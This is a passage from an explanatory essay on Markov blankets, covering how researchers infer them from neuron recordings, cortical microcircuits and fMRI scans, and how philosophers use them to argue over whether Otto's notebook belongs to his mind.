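Some of the 30 false links may not be errors, either. Suppose neuron 2 shares one input with neuron 1 and its other input with neuron 3. Knowing what neuron 2 did makes its two inputs dependent, like rain and the sprinkler, and that makes neurons 1 and 3 dependent too. Chen's scoring treats the pair as unlinked, so a link between them counts as false.

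Chen also analysed recordings of 89 neurons in the motor cortex of mice that had learned to lick left or right. The method produced one network for each of 53 trials, and sorting the networks into two groups matched the direction of the lick in 49 of the trials. The networks evidently contain useful information about behaviour. But nobody knows the neurons' true blankets, so the result can't show that the method found them.

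*Estimation of neuronal interaction graph from spike train data* (2016) takes another approach, comparing stretches of past activity that are identical except for what one neuron did. If the estimated probability that a second neuron fires next differs by more than a chosen threshold, the method counts the first neuron as an influence on the second. With enough data, the estimate becomes correct if the recording includes every neuron that influences the second one and some other assumptions hold. This is closer to a time-unrolled blanket, but it finds only a neuron's parents, not its children or co-parents.

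Recordings rarely include every relevant neuron, so *Efficient methods for sampling spike trains in networks of coupled neurons* (2011) treats unrecorded neurons as hidden variables, and describes including them in estimates of connectivity as challenging. At the much coarser scale of brain regions, *Multiscale parcellation of dynamic causal models of the brain* (Zarghami, 2026) tested directly for dependence across blankets inferred from couplings. Under a linear model with few connections, it mostly found none.

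These methods don't test the blanket of voltages, because they use one variable per neuron or region and so can't distinguish a neuron's voltage from its conductance. A direct test would need the voltage and conductance of both neurons at the same moments, along with the recent history of the voltages. These would be difficult to measure in living tissue, but a simulation of two Hodgkin–Huxley neurons with noisy channels would provide them all.

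## Cortical columns, brain regions and networks

Structures larger than a cell have no membrane to compare a blanket with. A cortical column is a narrow cylinder of tissue, roughly half a millimetre across, that runs through the layers of the cerebral cortex. Nothing encloses it, and its cells mingle with those of neighbouring columns. Brain regions and networks of regions have even vaguer edges. But neuroscientists still need to divide the brain into parts. Hipólito and colleagues give the example of a theory that links schizophrenia to faulty connections between brain regions. To test it, researchers must decide which parts are supposed to be disconnected from each other.

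### The canonical microcircuit

Hipólito and her co-authors describe a column using the canonical microcircuit, a standard wiring model that researchers fit to brain scans and electrical recordings. It has four populations of cells. Spiny stellate cells receive signals from columns closer to the senses, and inhibitory interneurons dampen the activity of nearby cells. The other two populations are pyramidal cells, which carry signals out of the column. Superficial pyramidal cells, in the upper layers, mostly send signals forward, away from the senses, and deep pyramidal cells mostly send signals back. Each population follows the same equations as a cell in the two-neuron model.

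Suppose that column 1 is closer to the senses and sends signals forward to column 2. From the point of view of column 1, the labels are:

| Population | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stellate cells and interneurons | Internal | External |
| Superficial pyramidal cells | Active | (External) |
| Deep pyramidal cells | (Internal) | Sensory |

The paper doesn't label two of the populations, so their labels, shown in brackets, are inferred from the rules. The other labels depend on the absence of two connections. Column 2's stellate cells and interneurons don't reach column 1, so no external state influences the active states. Column 1's stellate cells and interneurons don't reach column 2 either, so they can't influence the sensory states. As with the neuron, half of the blanket is part of the neighbour.

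The labels depend on how much of the brain the model includes. If the modeller adds a third column that sends signals forward to column 1, column 1's deep pyramidal cells can send signals back to it, so they change from internal to active. The labels also depend on scale. A pyramidal cell's conductance is internal to that cell, but in the column model the conductance of the superficial population is part of the blanket.

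Hipólito and her co-authors also point out that "internal" and "external" can be swapped. Relative to column 2, its own stellate cells and interneurons are internal, its deep pyramidal cells are active, and column 1's superficial pyramidal cells are sensory, but the blanket still contains the same two populations.

In this model every blanket population is either sensory or active, so if the noises are independent, the histories of the two populations separate the columns exactly, but their present activity generally doesn't. Superficial pyramidal cells influence both the next column and other cells in their own, which is the pattern that breaks the blanket in Aguilera's weakly coupled systems. Hipólito and her co-authors treat the asymmetry between forward and backward connections as the key to moving up to larger scales. This asymmetry is also a reason to doubt that a column has an exact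 blanket at any one moment.

### Whole networks as states

The same paper also labels entire brain networks, at the next level up. The visual networks are internal, and the dorsal and ventral attention networks are active. The default mode network, which is most active when people are resting or daydreaming, is sensory, and the sensorimotor network is external. Again, the labels work equally well in reverse.

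Calling the default mode network "sensory" in this diagram means only that the internal networks don't influence it. The label sounds odd because the visual networks are the ones that receive signals from the eyes. Hipólito and her co-authors warn that the connections and anatomy in the diagram "should not be taken too seriously". The example illustrates what a blanket made of networks would look like, but finding one requires data.

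### One person's brain scan

Friston, Fagerholm and colleagues (2021), in *Parcels and particles*, started from a recording of one person's brain made with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks the changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. The person looked at a fixed point, at stationary dots or at dots moving outward from the centre of a screen. In some periods the person tried to detect changes in the dots' speed, although the speed never changed. The analysis covers 360 scans, taken 3.22 seconds apart.

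They first reduced the brain to 1,024 small regions. They found the voxel (the smallest unit of the image, here a 3 mm cube) whose signal varied most, summarised all voxels within about 4 mm of it as a single pattern of activity, removed those voxels, and repeated this on the rest.

They then estimated how strongly each region influences every other. They assumed that each region's rate of change is a weighted sum of the activity in all the regions plus noise, and allowed for the lag between neural activity and blood flow. The weights form a matrix with more than a million entries, but 360 scans of 1,024 regions provide only about 370,000 measurements, so the method also needs prior assumptions to determine the weights. It treats weights as small unless there is evidence that they are larger, and assumes that links run in both directions and span at most 32 mm, except between mirror-image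 positions in the two hemispheres.

Finally, they removed each pair of links whose absence made the model at least 20 times as probable given the data. This eliminated nearly 60% of the estimated links. Models that limited links to about 18 mm did best.

### How regions become particles

To find blankets, Friston and colleagues used the method from the primordial soup. They took the region with the strongest links to others as the first internal region, and called it and its blanket a "particle". They then chose another internal region from those that remained, and continued until every region was assigned to a particle. Towards the end, no remaining region could serve as an internal region, because each already lay in the blanket around some earlier particle. The method then allows particles that have no internal state.

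Because links run both ways, the internal region's parents are also its children, and the co-parents are regions two links away. Every region linked to a direct neighbour of the internal region is therefore part of the particle, so the direct neighbours have no links to external regions. This makes all the direct neighbours active, and any sensory states are two links away. Signals from outside have to pass through both layers to reach the internal region. This arrangement is stricter than the rules require, since they allow active states to influence external ones directly.

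The first particle has one internal region, 29 active ones and 44 sensory ones, and covers the primary visual cortex and areas next to it. Friston and his co-authors compare its shape to a fried egg. As in the soup, short links make a compact shape almost inevitable. But most particles at this scale have matching parts in the left and right hemispheres, so a single blanket can consist of two patches on opposite sides of the head, which no continuous surface could represent. The patches match partly because the model allowed long links only between mirror-image positions.

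### Blankets of blankets

To move up a scale, Friston and colleagues discarded the internal states, reasoning that particles influence each other only through their blankets. For each blanket, they kept the patterns of activity that fade most slowly, at most eight of them. They then used these patterns as the states at the next scale and repeated the grouping.

| Scale | Particles | Patterns kept | Typical time for a pattern to fade | Rough size of a particle |
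|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1 second | A few millimetres |
| 2 | 57 | 296 | Up to 10 seconds | A cortical area |
| 3 | 5 | 32 | 5 to 10 seconds | A lobe |
| 4 | 1 | 8 | 10 seconds | The whole brain |

At the third scale, the largest particle has 6 internal, 71 active and 87 sensory states, and covers the upper part of the cortex, including the parietal lobe. Three others cover frontal, rear visual and lower temporal areas. The fifth is a single sensory state near the front of the brain, so it has no internal states for a blanket to separate from external ones. The final particle has 8 internal states towards the front and 24 sensory states towards the back. It includes all 32 patterns, so no brain state is left outside it.

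Activity necessarily gets slower at each scale, because each step keeps only the slowest patterns. The rate of slowing is more informative. From one scale to the next, size grows by a factor of 2.13 and duration by 2.37, so duration is proportional to size to the power 1.14. Friston and his co-authors extend this as far as an international conference, 310 metres wide and four days long, but advise readers not to take it too seriously. They note that an analysis of calcium imaging in mice gave a similar power, 1.47. That analysis grouped the tissue into plain spatial blocks, so this kind of scaling is not evidence for Markov blankets.

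They also found faster rhythms towards the back of the brain than the front, as earlier research had. The method has no obvious feature that would produce this pattern, so the particles seem to preserve something real about brain activity. Other ways of grouping neighbouring regions might also preserve it.

Ramstead and colleagues overstate the study when they cite it as demonstrating that brain regions form "Markovian parcels". The method identifies blankets from missing links, and would find particles in almost any network with few, mostly local links. The study does not test whether the two sides of a blanket are independent. It also holds the links fixed, even though the experiment was designed to change them by shifting the person's attention. Some of the large-scale patterns would grow without limit if the linear model were taken literally. Friston and his co-authors acknowledge the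 last two problems and describe their analysis as a proof of principle.

### A vast number of partitions

Friston and colleagues write that any coupled system has "a vast number of particular partitions", meaning ways to divide it into particles. Changing which internal regions are chosen, or how many, produces different particles. They call their own choice sensible but somewhat arbitrary. They had hoped to offer a practical way of dividing up the brain, but gave this up partly because they could not establish a unique partition.

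In a row of ten regions, each linked to its neighbours in both directions, the particles depend on which region is chosen as the first internal one. If it is region 3, the first particle contains regions 1 to 5, and region 8 can then be internal to a second particle containing regions 6 to 10. If it is region 5, the first particle contains regions 3 to 7. Region 10 can then form a smaller particle with regions 8 and 9, and regions 1 and 2 are left over with no internal state. When all the links are equally strong, regions 3 and 5 are equally well connected, so the rule doesn't favour starting with either.

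Friston and his co-authors suggest either comparing many partitions and trusting only the findings that appear in all of them, or looking for a best partition. A reviewer also suggested centring the particles on regions from a standard brain atlas. This would make studies easier to compare, but the atlas would then determine where the boundaries are drawn.

In 2026, Zarghami, who was also an author of *Parcels and particles*, developed a method of searching for a best partition, using the same scan and 1,024 regions. The method divides the whole brain in two, then divides the parts again. For each possible cut, it compares the full model with one that lacks all the links across the cut. The full model usually has more support from the data, because brain regions interact strongly, so the method looks for the cut that reduces this support the least. In practice, it cuts links that are weak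 and uncertain.

Zarghami checks whether a division could be due to chance by comparing the network's best cut with the best cuts of 1,000 randomly rewired networks. In a trial on three small simulated networks, only the most clearly modular one passed, with a probability of 0.001 that a random network would do as well. For the other two, the probabilities were 0.10 and 0.40.

This is an improvement because it replaces an arbitrary starting region with a comparison that anyone can repeat. But the cut that does the least damage often separates a single region from all the rest, so the modeller has to add a preference, not derived from the data, for parts of similar size. The modeller can then use the data to rank the balanced cuts.

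### Testing for independence

Another way to choose among partitions is to keep only those that pass a test of conditional independence. *Oscillatory dynamics as the coordination layer of the organism* (2026) proposes that a blanket is valid if the conditional mutual information between the two interiors, given both blankets, is approximately zero. This is the right quantity to measure, and it applies where there is no physical boundary. For cells and organs, however, the paper takes the physical boundary as the blanket and checks independence only "where relevant". The hormone example suggests that the test is relevant there too.

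Zarghami did test for dependence across the partitions of the scan and mostly found none, but this result is hard to interpret because each region's signal summarizes millions of neurons. *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray--Scott Spots?* points out that replacing the two sides of a blanket with summaries can never increase the conditional mutual information between them. Dependence between the summaries therefore implies dependence between the full states, but the full states can still be dependent when the summaries are not. This guarantee assumes that the blanket itself stays the same. In fMRI the blanket is also a summary, and it may omit some of what separates the two sides, so the measured dependence can be too high as well as too low.

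Passing the test wouldn't single out one partition anyway. In the simulation of chemical spots, empty discs passed more easily than spots did.

### Whether one has to know the equations first

Wiktor Rorot and three colleagues object to the whole search for Markov blankets in a commentary on the paper by Bruineberg and colleagues. In machine learning, people use Markov blankets as approximations. They argue that the free energy principle, at least in theory, needs an exact and unique blanket for each system, because it derives the system's apparent inference from the blanket's existence. Finding a blanket exactly would mean solving hard open problems about differential equations. They say that even the strong approximations in this literature start from a full description of the system's dynamics.

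Finding a Markov blanket requires the system's equations, and Rorot and his co-authors ask what new knowledge the blanket would give someone who already has them. The modeller has already assumed a boundary in deciding what to describe. If the system behaves as the free energy principle says, that follows from the equations, which came from a fallible study of the system and not from first principles.

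The blankets of Hipólito and colleagues fit this description, since they came from known equations. *Parcels and particles*, which Rorot and his co-authors cite as an attempt to find blankets, is a partial counterexample. It estimated the links between 1,024 regions, which nobody knew beforehand. But it assumed the form of the equations, and it needed the whole matrix of links before it could find any blanket.

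The objection about new knowledge is less damaging than it seems. A meteorologist who has the equations for air movement can still learn something by finding out where the storms are. Similarly, five particles can usefully summarize a million numbers, even though they contain nothing that the numbers don't. The objection is much stronger against the claim that blankets explain why a system behaves as it does, since the summary can't explain the equations it came from.

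Rorot and his co-authors recommend going back to approximate statistical methods, which look for blankets directly in data. Such methods require less prior knowledge and could help identify the units of a neural network. If a unit found this way behaved as the free energy principle predicts, the result would be more interesting because nobody would have built that behaviour in. Rorot and his co-authors want many simple methods instead of one powerful one, since comparing methods with different weaknesses can reveal errors in each. However, an approximate blanket can't support Friston's conclusions about what things are.

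This seems like good advice for anyone who studies the brain. Chen's analysis of neurons in the mouse motor cortex is an example of the work they have in mind. Beck and Ramstead's algorithm falls in between, because it learns the dynamics along with the labels and so doesn't need the equations in advance.

### Nested blankets and the inner screen

If each particle contains smaller ones, every scale has its own inside and outside. *Self-orthogonalizing attractor neural networks emerging from the free energy principle* (2025) describes this in general terms, dividing the internal states of a large particle into smaller, overlapping particles, each with its own blanket. A state internal to one of them can therefore be external to another. Some of the small particles also share in the large particle's blanket, through which they interact with the surroundings.

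*The inner screen model of consciousness* explains how such blankets combine. When two systems join, the parts of their blankets that still face the shared surroundings form the blanket of the pair, and the part between them becomes an internal blanket. Each system's surroundings then include the other system, while the pair's do not. The paper applies this upwards from neurons to microcircuits, regions and networks, and downwards to dendrites and synapses.

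The exchange of signals determines how these blankets are arranged, and none of them has to follow the surfaces of cells. For any one level in the brain's hierarchy, the signals it sends to higher levels are active states and the signals it receives from them are sensory states, which agrees with the labelling of column 1. The paper's labels for a single neuron are less consistent. It labels the voltage on the receiving side of a synapse as sensory, although the receiving cell's own conductance changes that voltage, which violates the rule for sensory states.

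The inner screen model's main claim is that consciousness belongs to an innermost blanket. No further blanket can divide this blanket's internal states, and its active states change how strongly the states outside it influence each other. The claim adds to an earlier hypothesis, based on the quantum version of the free energy principle and its screens, that any conscious system with even a short-term memory must contain a screen separating at least two of its parts.

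The paper identifies this second property with attention. People can attend to the sensations of breathing and do experience them, but they usually can't attend to their heartbeat and don't experience it. In the brain, the active states could be the brainstem cells that release neuromodulators, and the internal states would be the populations that send signals to those cells without receiving signals directly back.

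These are hypotheses, and the paper doesn't calculate a blanket from data to support them. A single region is enough to meet the requirement that the interior be indivisible, and in *Parcels and particles* the particles at the second scale have at most one internal region each, by design. The inner screen model therefore also requires the interior to be complex enough to control the rest of the system, but it doesn't specify how complex.

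Whether an interior divides into separate parts also depends on the variables used to describe it. At the fourth scale of *Parcels and particles*, the eight patterns that describe the whole brain don't influence each other, because the method selects patterns that don't. When the same activity is described region by region, the regions are densely connected.

The anatomy is also a problem for the model. The locus coeruleus, a small group of brainstem cells that releases the neuromodulator noradrenaline, sends fibres to almost the entire cortex, including the prefrontal areas that send signals to it. Because those areas receive direct input from the locus coeruleus, the model would have to exclude them from the innermost interior.

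## Whether a blanket can mark the edge of a mind

In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with a failing memory who writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in the notebook, much as other people consult their memories. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook is part of Otto's mind. Philosophers call this the extended mind thesis and still disagree about it.

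If the boundary that matters is statistical, the skull has no special status as the edge of the mind, and drawing the line there is not enough to exclude the notebook. Both sides have therefore turned to Markov blankets, and they have reached opposite conclusions.

### Four answers about Otto's notebook

Jakob Hohwy puts the notebook outside Otto's mind. *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket* (Clark, 2017) quotes a 2016 passage in which he says the mind begins at the sensory receptors and ends where the brain's predictions about movement reach their targets, mainly in the spinal cord. In his theory, these predictions act as commands to the muscles. Everything beyond these boundaries, including the rest of Otto's body, is a hidden cause that his brain has to infer. Hohwy's reason is that the brain can't distinguish between causes that produce the same signals at the receptors, so a demon who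 fed Otto's nerves the right signals could deceive him completely. On this view, Otto perceives an entry in his notebook just as he perceives a street sign.

Hohwy accepts that there are many nested blankets and that the choice among them is partly pragmatic. But he thinks one is privileged, because it surrounds the system that is best at returning to a limited range of states in the long run. A man with a gun may deal with a tiger better than a man without one, but Hohwy doesn't expect such combinations to last. He is less clear about which system the privileged blanket surrounds. In one passage it is the nervous system and in another the whole organism, and these have different blankets.

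Clark agrees that Otto has a blanket, but not that he has only one or that it stays where it is. He writes that supporters of the extended mind never denied that organisms have boundaries. They hold that the boundaries are multiple and changeable, and that a theorist's interests determine which ones to stress. He also distinguishes having a blanket from making predictions. A single cell that swims towards food has a blanket, but it may simply respond to the chemicals it meets without predicting anything. So a blanket around Otto's brain wouldn't show that his mind lies behind it, drawing inferences.

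Michael Kirchhoff and Julian Kiverstein accept Hohwy's long-run test and think Otto's notebook passes it. In *The Markov Blanketed Mind* they point out that Otto keeps consulting and maintaining the notebook, and without it his observations would keep clashing with his expectations. They compare him to a spider, whose web extends its sensory surface and helps it catch food. In *How to determine the boundaries of the mind* they present the blanket as a criterion for what belongs to a mind, and say this criterion does not beg the question about extended minds.

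*Multiscale integration* privileges no single boundary. Ramstead and his co-authors find blankets at every scale, from cells to organisms coupled with their surroundings, and argue that which one is relevant depends on the phenomenon and the researcher's question. A neurologist could use a blanket inside Otto's brain, while someone studying how he finds his way around the city could use one that includes the notebook. Ramstead and his co-authors still expect that some phenomena will require giving the brain priority over the body and world.

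| Position | Where the notebook is | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Hohwy | Outside | Which system best keeps to a limited range of states in the long run |
| Clark | Inside some blankets, which can shift | Partly what the theorist wants to explain |
| Kirchhoff and Kiverstein | Inside | Whether using it keeps prediction error low in the long run |
| *Multiscale integration* | Inside some blankets and outside others | The phenomenon and the question |

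### Testing the blankets on Otto

Can conditional independence decide between these answers? Suppose the museum is equally likely to be in any of 100 buildings. On Monday Otto sees the address on a poster and copies it into his notebook. By Thursday he has forgotten it, and the notebook is closed in his pocket. His friend Inga saw the same poster and remembers the address.

We start with the time-synchronous blanket, which uses only present values. On Thursday nothing that Otto sees or does carries the address. If we draw the blanket around Otto and his notebook, the entry inside still identifies the building outside, so the two sides share ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, of information that the blanket doesn't account for. Hohwy's smaller blanket passes as far as the address is concerned, because Otto's brain has lost all trace of it. This result doesn't support Hohwy, because the same blanket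 fails by 4.6 nats for Inga, whose brain still holds the address. Stored memory makes a blanket fail this test whether the memory is in neurons or on paper.

A time-unrolled blanket includes Monday's view of the poster. Anyone who has that record already knows the address, so neither Otto's notebook nor Inga's brain adds any information about it, and the blanket works whether the notebook is counted as inside or outside it. In a commentary on the paper by Bruineberg and colleagues, Menary and Gillett make the general point that a statistical blanket is compatible with both Clark's shifting boundary and Hohwy's fixed one.

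The larger blanket has to include the surface of the paper among its sensory states, because rain can smudge the ink and so change the notebook without acting through Otto's eyes. This is close to what Kirchhoff and Kiverstein say about the web. Including the surface also means that part of the notebook would belong to the blanket and not to the interior.

### Facchin's objections

In *Extended predictive minds*, the philosopher Marco Facchin argues that blankets do not help settle the dispute. He supports the extended mind, and he grants for the sake of argument that blankets are real boundaries. If a blanket is by definition the edge of an organism, he argues, then using it as the edge of the mind assumes that the notebook is outside. If there are many nested blankets, then where the mind ends depends on the rule used to choose one.

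The rule for choosing a blanket might be based on the researcher's interests. But whether the notebook is part of Otto's mind is supposed to be a fact about Otto. A scientist who cares only about the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory, doesn't shrink Otto's mind to that region. Facchin considers the reply that all the nested blankets really exist and we only choose which one to study according to our interests. This reply is coherent and fits the claim in *Multiscale integration* that cognition has no essential boundary, but it leaves open which blanket, if any, is the edge of Otto's mind. Someone who thinks that question has no answer needs an argument beyond the existence of many blankets, since a cell also lies inside many larger systems and still has an edge.

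The other candidate is the long-run test. Facchin notes that Hohwy, Kirchhoff and Kiverstein all use it and still disagree, so it can't make the boundary much easier to find. He then shows that it includes too much. Clothes help keep a person's temperature near 36.6°C, and people wear them for most of their lives. The liver also helps regulate temperature, and people usually keep the same one for life, unlike a coat. By this test, the liver would be part of the mind.

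It also leaves out too much. Suppose surgeons remove a piece of a child's brain after an injury, and she lives a long life with no cognitive impairment. The piece contributed nothing in the long run, because she spent most of her life without it. But before the operation, she surely thought with it. Under Clark and Chalmers's parity principle, we must judge external resources by the same standard as parts of the brain. If brief use doesn't disqualify brain tissue, it shouldn't disqualify a notebook that Otto loses after a month.

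Hohwy's version has a further problem, which is mathematical. He describes the privileged system as one of minimal entropy. For discrete states, the entropy of two things together is never lower than the entropy of either alone:

H(brain, notebook) = H(brain) + H(notebook | brain) ≥ H(brain).

If we rank systems by the entropy of all their states, leaving out the notebook can only improve a system's rank, but so can leaving out half the brain. Hohwy says the range of states must not be too small, which presumably rules this out, but the definition of a blanket doesn't set a minimum.

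A reviewer of Facchin's paper suggested distinguishing what supports a system from what constitutes it. If a man on fire jumps into a pond, the pond supports his continued existence, but nobody thinks it is part of his mind. This distinction seems right, but conditional independence doesn't capture it. Facchin requires, at minimum, that a part of the mind do something with information, such as storing it or responding to it. Otto's notebook meets this requirement, but his coat doesn't. The requirement is too weak to settle the matter alone, since a public library also stores information, but without referring to blankets it sorts these cases better than the long-run test does.

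Two of Facchin's other arguments are less decisive. He says that identifying a system by its blanket is circular, because Pearl's rule gives the blanket of a variable that someone has already chosen. He is right about Pearl's rule, and the primordial soup also needed a starting cluster. But Beck and Ramstead's algorithm groups variables without starting from a named object, so the circularity objection doesn't apply to it. We would still have to choose which of its groups was Otto's mind.

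Facchin also worries about what a blanket could contain. Depression is correlated with divorce, job loss and humiliation. A statistical model of a person might include these variables, and some might end up in the blanket around the person's mental states. Unemployment is hard to understand as an interface between a mind and the world. Facchin admits that nobody has yet drawn such a boundary. But the definition allows it because it puts no limit on what the variables can stand for, which is also why a blanket needs no membrane.

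Internalists could try to win by definition. If the mind is whatever lies inside the relevant blanket, and "internal" means inside that blanket, then every part of every mind is internal. Hohwy noticed that this makes Clark an internalist. Clark replied that this isn't the internalism anyone was arguing about, and Facchin calls the victory vacuous. Everyone could accept the definition and still disagree about whether the notebook is part of the mind.

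### The gap between two obstacles

The argument so far has assumed a list of variables to divide. Raja, Valluri and colleagues (2021), in *The Markov Blanket Trick*, question what goes into that list. They argue that active inference, the account of perception and action that accompanies the free energy principle, presupposes successful perception and action instead of explaining them. Four of them give an example in a commentary on the paper by Bruineberg and colleagues. An animal has to tell whether it will fit through a gap between two obstacles. The modeller can describe the environment by the position of each obstacle or by the size of the gap. In the first case the animal has to infer the size of the gap from the two positions, and in the second it detects the size directly. These are rival theories of perception, and the modeller has to choose between them before looking for a blanket.

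We can't use conditional independence afterwards to choose between describing both positions and describing only the gap. A blanket that separates the animal's internal states from both positions also separates them from the gap, because the gap is the difference between the positions, so the same blanket works for both descriptions.

A defender of blankets could reply that a relational property can itself be an external state. For the gap this works. But Raja and his co-authors also have in mind affordances, the possibilities for action that an environment offers a particular animal, and these depend on the animal too. Let g be the width of the gap, w the width of the animal's body, and c = g − w the clearance. Suppose that g is external and w internal, that b is a blanket between them, and that both still vary once b is known. Then

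Cov(c, w | b) = −Var(w | b) and Cov(c, g | b) = Var(g | b).

Neither is zero, so the clearance depends on both an internal state and an external one. Treating it as internal or external would break the independence. It can't join the blanket either, because someone who knows c and w can work out g. For this choice of blanket, the result supports the claim by Raja and colleagues that affordances cut across the partition.

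The reply succeeds for other choices. If body width is a blanket state, then once the blanket is known, the clearance varies only with the gap and can be external. If the blanket is Hohwy's, the whole body is outside, so all three quantities are external and the clearance doesn't combine quantities from both sides of the blanket. A modeller who wants a wider blanket can also leave c out of the list and calculate it from g and w when needed. That is sensible, but it means deciding which variables count as states, and Raja and his co-authors said that decision had to come first.

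A modeller faces the same choice with Otto's notebook, and could record either the shape of every ink mark or whether the page holds an address that Otto can use. The second description depends partly on Otto, since he has to be able to read his own handwriting.

### Boundaries that a system makes for itself

In the same commentary, Raja and his co-authors share Nave's objection that a model with a blanket takes a cell's membrane as given. The model can describe what passes through the membrane, but not how the cell makes it. Nave reports that the slime mould *Dictyostelium* replaces its entire membrane in roughly four to ten minutes. Blankets with changing labels, like the ones Beck and Ramstead use for flames, can follow a boundary through this kind of turnover, but following it doesn't explain why the cell keeps having one.

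In *The Markov blankets of life*, Kirchhoff and his co-authors give part of an answer by describing how things with blankets can assemble themselves into a larger system that has its own blanket. This addresses how the parts come together but, as in the primordial soup, not where they come from.

In 2021, Thomas van Es and Michael Kirchhoff proposed adding autonomy as a further condition because they worried that the free energy principle applies to a pebble as readily as to an organism. They define an autonomous system as a network of processes that depend on one another, each of which would run down without the rest. A pebble has no such network, so the condition separates living things from pebbles, which the blanket alone doesn't do.

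Otto keeps his notebook up to date, and it may well help to keep him alive, but it could last for a century in a drawer after his death. The spider's web is a better candidate because the spider makes it and has to keep repairing it. Kirchhoff and Kiverstein's own criterion is looser. It requires only that the system as a whole produce and maintain itself, so the notebook can qualify as part of a larger system that does, but so can the coat. The stricter condition excludes the coat but admits the liver, which depends on the rest of Otto's body and helps to sustain it, just as his brain does. Autonomy is a plausible mark of life, but to find the edge of a mind within or around a living thing, one would have to say which of its processes are mental.

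### Clocks on a wall

In another commentary on the paper by Bruineberg and colleagues, the psychologist Lincoln Colling compares this argument to an earlier one, in which philosophers used a different piece of mathematics to argue for an extended mind. When people rotate their wrists in opposite phase and gradually speed up, the pattern eventually collapses and both wrists move in phase. A model with one parameter for speed and another for relative phase describes this well. It also describes two people sitting side by side and swinging their legs. Some philosophers argued that because the model is nonlinear, it can't be split into one part for each person, and concluded that the two people form a single system.

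But pendulum clocks synchronise in the same way. Two clocks will fall into step if they hang side by side on one wall, but not if they hang on opposite walls. The model describes the synchrony but doesn't predict which clocks will show it. That prediction requires knowing that the clocks shake the wall and that the wall carries the vibration between them. Colling concludes that facts about the mechanism justify applying the model, and so justify drawing the boundary around both clocks. He likewise challenges Markov blanket theorists to say on independent grounds where a given blanket belongs. He notes that *The Markov blankets of life* itself appeals to a sketch of the mechanism when it places a blanket around coupled pendulums.

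This objection seems the most useful, because it suggests what to look at in Otto's case. Facchin mentions the philosopher David Kaplan's proposal to test for mutual manipulability. Something is part of a mechanism if changing it changes what the mechanism does, and changing what the mechanism does also changes it. If someone replaces the address in the notebook with a wrong one, Otto walks to the wrong building. If Otto gets a new errand, he writes a new entry in the notebook. A street sign passes only the first half of the test, since a false sign would mislead him but his errands don't change what is written on it.

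The notebook and the sign differ on this test, although both fall outside Hohwy's blanket. Hohwy could reject the test, and it may count too much as part of the mind, such as a friend whom Otto phones every morning to go over his plans. But an argument about whether the friend belongs would concern what she and Otto do for each other, and it wouldn't need to mention conditional independence. As Facchin says of Kaplan's test, anyone who adopts it no longer needs blankets to find the boundaries of the mind.
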